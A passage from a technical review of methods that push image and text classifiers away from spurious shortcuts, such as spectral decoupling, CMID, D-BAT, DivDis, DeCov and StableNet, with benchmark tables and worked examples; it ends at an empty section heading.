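Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found a clearer case of this failure on a version of Coloured MNIST. Each training domain gave every digit its own colour, so colour always identified the digit, and the unseen domain used new colours. SD and all but one of the other methods usually misclassified more than 80% of the unseen images. This fits the objection that SD can do little when a spurious feature always predicts the label in training.

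### Should every clinical network use it?

In the abstract of their 2021 preprint, Pohjonen and colleagues recommended spectral decoupling for any network intended for clinical use. The journal version keeps the recommendation in its conclusions but drops it from the abstract, and adds a section on limitations. The evidence covers two diagnostic tasks and two architectures, and the prostate results are calculated per tile rather than per patient.

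The comparison also changes two things at once, because the SD networks had no weight decay. Pohjonen and colleagues tuned the strength of SD but not of weight decay, which they fixed at 0.0001 in the networks without SD. A third group of networks with neither penalty would have shown how much of the gain came from removing weight decay.

Galstyan and colleagues ran such a control on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. They froze a pretrained backbone and trained only the head. On the test hospital, the error was 7.7% with weight decay, 7.0% without it, and 7.0% with SD added to weight decay. On the validation hospital, the corresponding errors were 13.8%, 9.7% and 11.1%. Removing weight decay therefore did at least as well as adding SD on both hospitals. Their weight decay was a hundred times as strong as in the prostate study, so this finding does not explain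 the Radboud result. The choice of backbone mattered far more than either penalty, since a different network trained from scratch had an error of 28.7% on the test hospital.

SD didn't stand out in larger pathology comparisons either. *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 algorithms, including SD, in 7,560 training runs. The tasks were detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, recognising dividing cells, and detecting tumours of four organs. Self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels, and stain augmentation, which varies the colours during training, consistently outperformed the other methods. An earlier survey with its own benchmark, *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), also included SD and found no method that was best everywhere.

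SD adds almost no computation, so it is reasonable to try it alongside augmentation. The evidence does not support using it by default in all clinical networks, especially not as protection against a shortcut that developers could remove from the data.

### Hair colour, group by group

Hospital data contain many biases, and nobody knows exactly which ones a network uses. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) compared SD and six other methods with standard training on data where a network's use of biases can be measured more directly. The figures are percentage accuracies, averaged so that common and rare groups count equally.

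| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| SD | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |

The CelebA and GQA results each come from a single run, and the Biased MNIST results are averages over three runs. Group DRO needs labels for the biases, while SD and Learning from Failure do not.

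On CelebA, SD had the highest average of all the methods, just ahead of Group DRO, but the two methods' results on the separate groups differed.

| Group | Standard training | SD | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 42.8 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| Blond women | 83.3 | 96.6 | 92.1 |
| Non-blond men | 99.3 | 96.4 | 91.2 |
| Non-blond women | 95.9 | 88.0 | 90.9 |

SD raised accuracy by 30.5 points for blond men, the rare group, and lowered it by 2.9 points for non-blond men and 7.9 for non-blond women. The SD network had become more likely to classify people as blond, whatever their gender or hair colour. Reduced reliance on gender does not fully explain this, because that alone should have made the network less likely to classify women as blond.

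A rough calculation supports this. If we convert each accuracy into the log-odds of the answer "blond", the average difference between women and men of the same hair colour is 1.85 for standard training and 1.82 for SD, so SD hardly changed the influence of gender. The difference for Group DRO is 0.55. These numbers are uncertain because there was only one run per method, but the gap between Group DRO and the other two methods is large.

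SD would act this way because of its settings. Shrestha and colleagues kept Pezeshki and colleagues' targets, which favour the blond class, but selected a penalty more than a hundred times as strong. This penalty holds the outputs close to those targets.

### Seven biases at once

Biased MNIST is a dataset that Shrestha and colleagues built to test several biases together. Each image is a grid of nine cells with a handwritten digit in one of them, and the task is to name the digit. Seven other properties go with it in training:

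- the colour of the background
- the colour of the digit
- the position of the digit in the grid
- the shape of the distracting objects in the other cells
- the colour of those objects
- the pattern of a texture
- the colour of that texture

Each property has ten possible values, one for each digit. It takes the digit's value in 70% of the training images and one of the other nine values in the rest. In the test images each value is equally likely, so none of the seven properties helps predict the digit.

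None of these properties is very reliable alone in the training images, but together they are. A classifier that ignored the digit's shape and took a vote among the six properties other than position would name the right digit in about 97% of the training images but only 10% of the test images.

Shrestha and colleagues tested which properties a network relied on by comparing its accuracy on test images where a property matched the digit with its accuracy on the other test images. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

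| Property | Standard training | SD | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 31.2 | 31.2 | 15.8 |
| Digit colour | 35.9 | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| Digit position | 6.7 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Distractor shape | 30.0 | 34.2 | 22.2 |
| Distractor colour | 29.5 | 34.0 | 19.5 |
| Texture pattern | 30.3 | 33.1 | 21.4 |
| Texture colour | 25.5 | 32.3 | 20.5 |

Excluding position, the differences range from 25.5 to 35.9 points for standard training and from 31.2 to 34.2 points for SD. The SD network relied on the spurious properties more evenly, and slightly more on average. We should expect roughly this from a method that encourages a network to use every predictive feature when most of those features are spurious. However, differences of a few points over three runs may partly be due to chance.

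The tuning also suggests that SD had little benefit here. Shrestha and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.001 to 100, and the weakest, which nearly switched SD off, gave the best accuracy on unbiased validation images.

Puli and colleagues' account of SD does not easily explain this result. The number of properties that match the digit varies from image to image, so a network that relied on them would have uneven margins. Only the digit's shape is reliable in every image, so a penalty that favours even margins should have pushed the network towards shape. Perhaps the network evened out its margins by memorising the difficult images, which their theorem does not rule out.

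With labels for all seven properties, Group DRO had an accuracy of 16.6%, far below standard training, because the labels divide the data into very many tiny groups. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, was the only method well ahead of standard training. The results also depended on the architecture. The networks made little use of position until Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply position information, which raised the differences for position to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

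GQA, the third dataset, contains questions about photographs. Its biases come from ordinary regularities, such as the usual colours of bags, and nobody can label them all. The score is the average of two accuracies, one on questions with common answers and one on questions with rare answers. SD gained 2.1 points, the most of any method in the main comparison, but this result comes from one run, again with the weakest penalty on the grid.

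SD's gain on CelebA, with one bias, and its failure on Biased MNIST, with seven, show little about how the number of biases affects it. The two experiments also differ in their number of classes, their networks and the strength of their biases. Only the CelebA version of SD had separate targets for each class, and those targets may account for much of the gain. A better test would add biases one at a time to the same dataset.

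### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied two biases in one dataset, UrbanCars. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car in 95% of the training images, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Both are mismatched in 0.25%. The last three columns show how many points of accuracy each method lost on mismatched images.

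| Method | Bias labels used in training | In-distribution accuracy | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| SD | None | 97.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

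Group DRO with labels for the background alone reduced reliance on the background but more than doubled the accuracy lost when the object was mismatched. SD did not increase reliance on either shortcut. On images where both were mismatched, its accuracy was about 61%, compared with 28% for ERM. Its accuracy also dropped less on these images than that of last-layer retraining, which had labels for both biases. However, Li and colleagues used labelled validation images to decide when to stop training.

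They concluded that SD could mitigate only one of the shortcuts well, because the loss for mismatched backgrounds hardly changed. That may understate its effect. When only the background is mismatched, the object still indicates the right class, so a network that relies less on the object benefits less from it. For the loss to stay the same, the SD network must also have relied less on the background or more on the car. This is better evidence for SD than the CelebA result, because the two kinds of car are equally common, so there is no rare class for the penalty to favour.

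Li and colleagues found no such benefit on ImageNet. They tested several shortcuts, including a watermark that appears in many training pictures of cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered accuracy by 25.4 points with ERM and 26.0 with SD. Mismatched backgrounds lowered it by 5.2 points with ERM and 5.3 with SD. But they trained only the last layer on ImageNet, while on UrbanCars SD could also change what the backbone learned.

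## Penalising agreement with a simpler or a second model

FRR and spectral decoupling are designed to make a network use more features without first identifying the dominant one. Other methods train a second model to capture the dominant feature, then penalise the main network for agreeing with it. The penalty pushes the main network away from whatever the second model has learned, so the outcome depends heavily on that model.

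### A simple model that learns the shortcut

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, start from the hypothesis that spurious features are usually simple ones that still predict the label. Their method, CMID (conditional mutual information debiasing), has two stages. The first trains a model that is too simple to learn much beyond such features, for instance a small convolutional network for Waterbirds. The second trains the full network, here a ResNet-50, with a penalty on the information its predictions share with those of the simple model:

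$$\min_M \; L(M) + \lambda\, I(M; M_s \mid Y).$$

Here $M$ and $M_s$ stand for the predictions of the full and simple models, and $Y$ is the label. Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Conditional mutual information measures this within each class and averages over the classes:

$$I(M; M_s \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y) \sum_{m,s} p(m,s \mid y)\, \log \frac{p(m,s \mid y)}{p(m \mid y)\,p(s \mid y)}.$$

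For example, a dataset might contain ten swans, eight white and two black, and ten bears, eight black and two white. The simple model classifies by colour. The table shows how four possible full models classify the swans. Each makes the corresponding errors on the bears.

| Full model | White swans right | Black swans right | Accuracy | Conditional mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
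| Follows colour | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Misses one black swan | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 90% | 0.27 |
| Misses one white swan | 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 90% | 0.03 |
| Always right | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0 |

In the second row, both models answer "swan" for 80% of the swans and "bear" for 10%, and on the remaining 10% only the full model answers "swan". The full model therefore answers "swan" for 90% of the swans and the simple model for 80%, which gives

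$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.9\cdot 0.8} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9\cdot 0.2} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.1\cdot 0.2} = 0.27.$$

The two middle models are equally accurate, but the penalty is about eight times as large for the one whose errors coincide with the simple model's.

The example also shows why the penalty has to condition on the label. The model that is always right agrees with the colour model on 16 of the 20 animals, because colour usually matches the label. Without conditioning, the mutual information between their predictions is 0.28 bits, so the penalty would penalise a perfect classifier.

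### Estimating the penalty during training

Gradient descent can't use this formula directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every predicted class unchanged. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore replace the hard decision with a steep S-shaped curve. If a model gives the class "swan" probability $p$, the prediction counts as "swan" to the degree

$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-12.5\,(p-0.5)}}.$$

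A "swan" probability of 0.6 then becomes 0.78, and one of 0.8 becomes 0.98. The probabilities in the formula are averages of these values, and of their products for the two models, over the examples of each class in a training batch. The penalty strength grows during training. On Waterbirds it rises from 20 to about 520 after 100 epochs.

Vasudeva and colleagues chose mutual information because it captures every kind of dependence, including nonlinear dependence. With two classes, the estimate loses this advantage because it is zero exactly when the two models' values of $u$ are uncorrelated within each class. A penalty on that correlation would have the same minimum.

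The soft values matter most when the shortcut has no exceptions. If every swan is white and every bear black, the colour model's hard predictions are the same throughout each class, so they share no information with any other model's predictions once we know the label. Its soft values can still vary, because it may be less confident about a greyish swan. The penalty then discourages the full model from being less confident about the same swan. If all the swans are equally white, this signal also disappears, as it does for FRR.

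Vasudeva and colleagues tested this case on synthetic data from Shah and colleagues, in which a straight line separates the classes on one feature, but separating them on a second feature takes a boundary made of several straight pieces. CMID produced a boundary that used both features. Just train twice (JTT) did not. It retrains a network with extra weight on the examples an earlier model got wrong, and here the earlier model made no errors. But the signal was weak, and on the harder version CMID needed a starting penalty strength of 3,000, compared with at most 75 on the real datasets.

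### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns linear models trained with squared error. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. Each of $d$ reliable features is normally distributed around $y\mu_1$ with standard deviation $\sigma_1$. One spurious feature is normally distributed around $a\mu_2$ with standard deviation $\sigma_2$, where $a$ equals the label with probability $\eta > 0.5$. The simple model can use only one feature, which the theorem assumes is the spurious one.

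The full model minimises the squared error while keeping the conditional mutual information below $\tfrac12\ln(1+c^2)$. If the ERM solution exceeds this limit, the theorem gives the new ratio of the weights as

$$\frac{|w_{\text{spurious}}|}{|w_{\text{reliable}}|} = c\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

As $c$ approaches zero, so does the weight on the spurious feature.

Suppose shape is the reliable feature and colour is the spurious one, with $\mu_1=\mu_2=1$, $\sigma_1=1$, $\sigma_2=0.2$ and $\eta=0.9$. ERM then gives colour twice the weight of shape. With $c=0.1$, the formula reduces colour's weight to half that of shape.

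The real reduction is larger because the proof simplifies by treating colour, given the label, as normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_2$. A tenth of the swans are black, so colour varies much more than that within the class. When we account for this, the same limit reduces the weight of colour to about 0.16 times that of shape. The conclusion for small $c$ stays the same.

The assumption about the simple model is more important. In this example, colour is the best single feature only because it matches the label 90% of the time. If it matched 80% of the time, shape would be better and the simple model would learn shape. The penalty would then remove shape from the full model, which would rely on colour alone as the limit approached zero. The full model would be right about 80% of the time in training and about 20% of the time if the correlation between colour and label reversed.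 ERM would have given shape slightly more weight than colour.

So the theorem's guarantee applies to whichever feature the simple model learns, spurious or not. Both features in this setting are equally simple for a linear model, and the simple model learns the more predictive one. A second result, for data from several environments, shows that CMID can recover the best predictor whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. It also assumes that the simple model learns only unstable features and that the stable ones are complex.

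### Are spurious features the simple ones?

Vasudeva and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training simple models to recognise the spurious and intended features separately, without the correlation between them. For example, for Waterbirds they used landscape photographs for the spurious feature and cut-out birds for the intended one. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Accuracy | Intended feature | Accuracy |
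|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Colour | 100 | Digit shape | 86.6 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 78.4 | Bird type | 60.4 |
| CelebA | Gender | 88.3 | Hair colour | 84.3 |

On the first two datasets, the spurious feature was clearly easier for the simple model. Full-sized networks reached about 96% on the intended features, so those features were learnable. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained the simple models on the actual biased tasks, the models relied on the spurious feature. On coloured digits, the simple model scored 10.7% on test images where colour matched the label 10% of the time.

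On CelebA, the two features were about equally hard, and Vasudeva and colleagues accept that their hypothesis doesn't hold there. The hypothesis is plausible for the text datasets, where the spurious features include negation words, but they did not run the same comparison on text. The hypothesis therefore fits two of the three datasets they compared, both of which researchers had built by adding a shortcut to existing images.

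They also acknowledge that a simple, predictive feature may be the right one for a task. If the task were to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, a simple model would learn colour, and CMID would push the full network towards size or background.

### Results on birds, faces and text

CMID's main results cover two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are spuriously correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious features are mentions of groups defined by gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

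| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | JTT | CMID | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.6 / 84.3 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 84.5 / 75.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 80.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 71.5 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 84.2 / 74.8 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

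CMID improved worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. Its best result was on CivilComments, where it beat Group DRO, the only method here that uses group labels in training. But it lost to JTT on the other three. It also lowered average accuracy, by 1 point on MultiNLI and by 8 to 11 points on the other datasets. Vasudeva and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier work and chose CMID's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

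They describe CMID as not very effective on CelebA and attribute this to the similar difficulty of the two features. Yet worst-group accuracy there rose by 28 points, the largest gain of the four. This may reflect a weak baseline more than CMID's effectiveness, since Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% on CelebA with well-tuned ERM, which would put CMID only 2.5 points ahead.

On Waterbirds, Vasudeva and colleagues also compared four choices of simple model: a linear model, a shallow convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. The shallow network worked best, presumably because a linear model could not recognise backgrounds and the ResNets had also learned something about birds. CMID gave better worst-group accuracy than ERM with all four. It helped much less when the full network was a vision transformer, an architecture without convolutions, raising worst-group accuracy only from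 67.3% to 70.1%.

On the version of Coloured MNIST with 25% wrong labels, CMID scored 68.9% after the colours reversed, about the same as the 68.4% that Pezeshki and colleagues reported for SD. Vasudeva and colleagues then added a small patch whose position was a second spurious feature. CMID scored 59.4%, JTT 56.2% and ERM 14.0%. IRM, which requires environment labels, fell from 66.9% with one spurious feature to 13.4% with two. A single simple model can learn both colour and patch position, so CMID does not need a separate penalty for each.

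The results on hospital images are less clear. On Camelyon17, CMID raised accuracy at the test hospital from 66.5% to 77.9%, but JTT reached 78.0%. CMID's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across three runs.

The simple model does not always have to be simpler than the full one. In an experiment on whether networks recognise objects by texture or shape, both were ResNet-18s, and the simple model was useful because it already relied on texture. The test images had the shape of one object and the texture of another. Among answers that correctly identified one of the two, CMID raised the share based on shape from 31.0% to 40.2%, and JTT reached 39.9%.

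### Many models with different input gradients

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) trains a set of similar classifiers on the same data and penalises them for responding to the same changes in the input. Someone then picks one classifier from the set, so the method does not assume in advance that the simple feature is spurious.

The input gradient of a classifier is the list of derivatives of its score with respect to each input value. It shows which parts of the input would change the score most. For classifiers $g_1,\dots,g_K$, the penalty adds up the dot products of these gradients over all pairs and averages over the training examples:

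$$R = \sum_{i<j} \frac1n \sum_{x} \nabla g_i(x)\cdot\nabla g_j(x).$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is classifier $i$'s score for the class it predicts, and $x$ can be the image or the hidden features from a frozen backbone. The total loss is the sum of the classifiers' ordinary losses plus $\lambda R$.

For a linear head, the gradient is the list of weights. In the example with white swans at (3, 1) and black bears at (−3, −1), the maximum-margin head has weights (0.30, 0.10), so two copies of it have a dot product of 0.10. A colour-only head and a shape-only head have a dot product of zero, and both classify every training example correctly. The penalty therefore favours a set in which one classifier uses colour and another uses shape.

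The dot product can also be negative, so the penalty can favour a diverse set that contains classifiers worse than the ordinary one. A head with weights of 0.5 on colour and −0.5 on shape correctly gives the white swan a logit of +1. Its dot product with the shape-only head is −0.5, so this pair has a lower penalty than the colour-only and shape-only pair. But the negative weight makes a swan's shape count as evidence for a bear.

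Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues tested the method on collages of four images, which extend the joined images of Shah and colleagues. Each collage contains a handwritten digit from MNIST, a house number from SVHN, an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, any one of the four images is enough to tell which of two classes the collage belongs to. In each of four test sets, only one of the images still predicts the label, so the results show which images a classifier uses.

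An ordinary network classified almost perfectly when the MNIST digit was informative but performed at chance, about 50%, on the other three test sets. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues trained sets of 8 to 96 classifiers with the gradient penalty, and these sets also included classifiers that used the harder images. Because the four images are not equally easy to classify, they compared the best classifier in each set with a model trained directly on data where only the relevant image was informative. Training the classifiers one after another, instead of together, did not work.

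For each test set, they picked the best classifier using that test set's labels. The experiment therefore shows that the set of trained classifiers contained a suitable one, but a user without such labels could not have identified it. They acknowledge this and argue that generalising out of distribution always requires information beyond ordinary training examples, such as several training environments or examples with one property changed. Their method still needs that information, but only when selecting a model. This is an advantage if a few informative labels become available only after training, but choosing a model without any data from the target conditions remains a separate problem.

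They also tested the method on PACS and on BAR, a set of photographs of actions such as climbing, whose test images show the actions outside their usual settings. They chose the penalty weight for BAR using the test set, so the gains on BAR are probably overstated.

For photographs, the classifiers share a frozen, pretrained backbone. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) points out that they can then use only the features this backbone has kept. FRR-L has the same limitation.

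### Making models disagree on unlabelled data

Two methods from 2022 detect differences between models' predictions on unlabelled images from the target conditions. If one model classifies by colour and another by shape, they give the same answers on white swans and black bears but different answers on a black swan. Training can detect this difference without a label for the black swan.

Pagliardini and colleagues call their method D-BAT (diversity by disagreement training). It trains one model normally and then a second model that has to fit the training data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled image is

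$$-\ln\left(p_1 (1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\right),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to "swan". If both say 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second says 0.1 instead, it is 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues justify D-BAT with a worst-case argument. They assume that some function is right on both the training data and the target data, although the true labels of the unlabelled target images are unknown. The first model's error on the target data is then at most its greatest possible disagreement there with a function that fits the training data. D-BAT searches for this worst case by training the second model to disagree with the first as much as possible. Training both models together proved unstable, so D-BAT trains them in sequence, although simultaneous training worked for the gradient penalty.

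Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, object to rewarding disagreement alone, because a model that gives the opposite of another's answer on every target image may use exactly the same feature. Their method, DivDis, therefore trains several heads on one backbone to make statistically independent predictions. It penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled target images, without conditioning on the label. A further penalty keeps the proportion of images that each head assigns to each class close to an expected value, which stops a head from assigning every image to the same class.

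After training, DivDis selects a head using the labels of the images on which the heads disagree most. Sixteen labels were enough in most experiments. When the spurious feature always matched the label in training, DivDis with four target labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Lee and colleagues also reported that DivDis improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by over 15% when they tuned its settings without background labels.

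### What the unlabelled data must look like

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that each method depends on a particular mix of unlabelled images. The table shows why by comparing a colour model with a shape model on three sets of unlabelled photographs, each with equal numbers of swans and bears.

| Unlabelled photographs | How often the models agree | Mutual information (bits) |
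|---|---|---|
| Only white swans and black bears | 100% | 1 |
| All four combinations equally common | 50% | 0 |
| Only black swans and white bears | 0% | 1 |

D-BAT minimises agreement between the two models, so it favours the colour and shape pair in the last row. DivDis minimises mutual information, so it favours that pair in the middle row but penalises it in the last, where each model's answer determines the other's. In the first row, the unlabelled photographs resemble the training data, so neither method can separate the two features.

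Benoit and colleagues proved that, in a two-feature task, D-BAT does best when the unlabelled data reverse the correlation between the features, and DivDis does best when the data are balanced. They found the same pattern on digits joined to photographs. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points under other conditions, and tuning the penalty strength did not make up the loss. Someone who doesn't know the spurious feature can't easily check whether the unlabelled data have the right mix.

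The choice of network and its pretraining also affected accuracy. On OfficeHome and a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in training, switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which would do best.

Adding more models did not help. For the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five models, and DivDis's stayed between 48% and 52%. Benoit and colleagues took the most accurate model from each set in all these comparisons, so a poor selection rule can't explain the failures.

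A second theorem helps to explain why training many different models is not enough by itself. For $n$ test examples, there can be $2n-1$ models that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of the test examples, and are no better than guessing. Diversity is useful only if the network already tends to learn sensible features, so that the alternatives it finds are sensible too.

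The architecture that works best with D-BAT can depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the training images fixed and built two sets of unlabelled images, each designed to suit D-BAT with one architecture. With the first set, a fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. With the second, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. The two architectures start from different shortcuts, so D-BAT pushes their second models in different directions.

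Benoit and colleagues note that methods based on unlabelled data far outperform those based on input gradients when the spurious feature always, or almost always, matches the label. However, the methods based on unlabelled data require unlabelled images from the target conditions, while the gradient penalty and CMID do not.

### Diversity during adaptation

Recent work applies the same penalties after training. In test-time adaptation, a trained network adjusts some of its weights on unlabelled test images, usually by making its own predictions more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method five times on blurred ImageNet photographs. The runs ended with almost identical confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so confidence alone did not determine which solution the network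 reached.

Their remedy adapts several copies of the network's normalisation layers together, penalises the copies for being too similar and averages their predictions. The penalties they tried include disagreement between outputs and a version of the input-gradient penalty, which stabilised adaptation most. (The printed formula for the gradient penalty has the wrong sign and would reward alignment, contrary to the accompanying explanation.)

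Accuracy rose by 3 to 4% when the test images had a mixture of corruptions and by 2 to 3% when the network adapted to one image at a time. In the one-image setting, keeping several copies alone gave a vision transformer a gain of 2.23%, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging. Averaging also removes the need to pick a model, but it helps less when most of the copies share the same spurious feature, because those copies dominate the average.

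## Decorrelating units and suppressing the strongest directions

The penalties on agreement compare two or more models. A single network can also be redundant, because many of its hidden units may encode nearly the same feature. The most direct response is to penalise the units for varying together. Other methods find the features the network learns first, then erase or block them so that it has to use others.

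### Covariance between hidden units

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, proposed a penalty called DeCov. If $h_i^n$ is the output of hidden unit $i$ on example $n$, and $\mu_i$ is its average over a batch of $N$ examples, the covariance of units $i$ and $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(h_i^n-\mu_i)(h_j^n-\mu_j).$$

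DeCov is half the sum of the squared covariances between different units:

$$L_{\text{DeCov}} = \tfrac12\left(\lVert C\rVert_F^2 - \lVert \text{diag}(C)\rVert_2^2\right).$$

The second term removes the diagonal of $C$, which holds each unit's own variance, because a unit has to vary to be useful.

Suppose a unit outputs 1, 1, −1, −1 on a batch of four examples. A second unit with the same outputs has a covariance of 1 with it, while one that outputs 1, −1, 1, −1 has a covariance of 0:

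$$C_{\text{identical}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\text{independent}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The penalty is $\tfrac12(4-2)=1$ for the identical pair and $\tfrac12(2-2)=0$ for the independent pair.

Two features that both predict the label are never independent, however, because both vary with the label. In the copied-feature example, where $x_1 = y + n_1$ and $x_2 = y + n_2$, two units that both copy $x_1$ have a penalty of $(13/12)^2 = 1.17$. Changing one of them to copy $x_2$ lowers the penalty only to 1, while switching it off lowers the penalty to zero. If every swan is equally white and has the same shape, DeCov penalises a colour unit and a shape unit as much as two colour units. Measuring covariance within each class would avoid much of this problem, but DeCov does not use the labels.

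Even when units are perfectly uncorrelated, the head can still rely mostly on the one with the largest variance. Suppose one unit carries $x_1$ and another carries $x_2 - \tfrac{12}{13}x_1$, the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ does not predict. Their covariance is zero, so the DeCov penalty is zero. But the second unit varies little and barely predicts the label on its own, so the maximum-margin head gives it little weight. The effective weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are then about 12 to 1, more lopsided than the 5 to 1 that came from five copies. If $x_1$ turns into noise, accuracy falls to 58%. Rescaling the two units to equal variance, as in Holstege and colleagues' method, would make the effective weights equal.

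Cogswell and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce overfitting, but one of their experiments also tests the network outside its training distribution. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the network has to identify both using 500 shared hidden units. In the training set, a left digit from 0 to 4 always appears with a right digit from 5 to 9. In the test set, the two digits are independent. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over four runs.

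| Method | Left digit | Right digit |
|---|---|---|
| No DeCov or dropout | 97.94 | 96.75 |
| Dropout | 98.45 | 97.39 |
| DeCov | 98.74 | 97.99 |
| DeCov and dropout | 98.59 | 97.81 |

DeCov eliminated 39% of the errors on the left digit and 38% on the right, which looks more like a general improvement than a correction for the false link. Cogswell and colleagues argue that it does correct for the link, because the gain was larger on the right digit, which the training data bias more strongly. But the right digit also had more errors to remove. Addepalli and colleagues tried a related constraint on the weights instead of the units, meant to make the head's weight matrix invertible, and it brought almost no improvement.

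### Reweighting the examples instead

The out-of-distribution evidence is stronger for StableNet (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*), which reweights the training examples instead of acting on the units directly. It searches for example weights that make the hidden features as independent of each other as possible, trains the network on the weighted examples, and repeats both steps.

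In a dataset with eight white swans, two black swans, eight black bears and two white bears, a weight of 0.625 for each common animal and 2.5 for each exception gives all four groups the same total weight. Colour and shape are then independent, so colour no longer predicts the label. StableNet can in principle find such weights without group labels. If the data contain only white swans and black bears, no weights can separate colour from shape, except by discarding one of the classes.

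Ordinary covariance misses nonlinear dependence. StableNet therefore passes each hidden feature through several random functions of the form

$$h(z) = \sqrt2\cos(\omega z+\phi),$$

with $\omega$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\phi$ uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. For every pair of features, it computes the weighted covariances between their transformed values, and it chooses the example weights that minimise the sum of the squares. Five functions per feature are usually enough. On photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts (the NICO dataset), removing only linear correlation worked less well.

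The table gives test accuracies in per cent. RSC, a competing method, repeatedly masks the hidden features that most influence the prediction.

| Test | Ordinary training | RSC | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, training domains of similar size | 79.9 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| PACS, one training domain five times as large | 72.9 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| VLCS, training domains of similar size | 72.5 | 76.2 | 77.7 |
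| VLCS, one training domain five times as large | 61.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| NICO, unfamiliar contexts | 51.7 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| Digits on random backgrounds | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| Digits on misleading backgrounds | 66.1 | 65.1 | 75.5 |

In the last row, 95% of each digit's training images share a type of background that is paired with a different digit in the test. StableNet gained 9 points there and almost nothing when the backgrounds were random, as expected if it works by breaking the link between background and digit. It breaks that link by making the background less useful, not by making the network use every predictive feature. The photograph results all come from a ResNet-18, so they are not comparable with FRR's, which come from a ResNet-50.

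### The feature sieve

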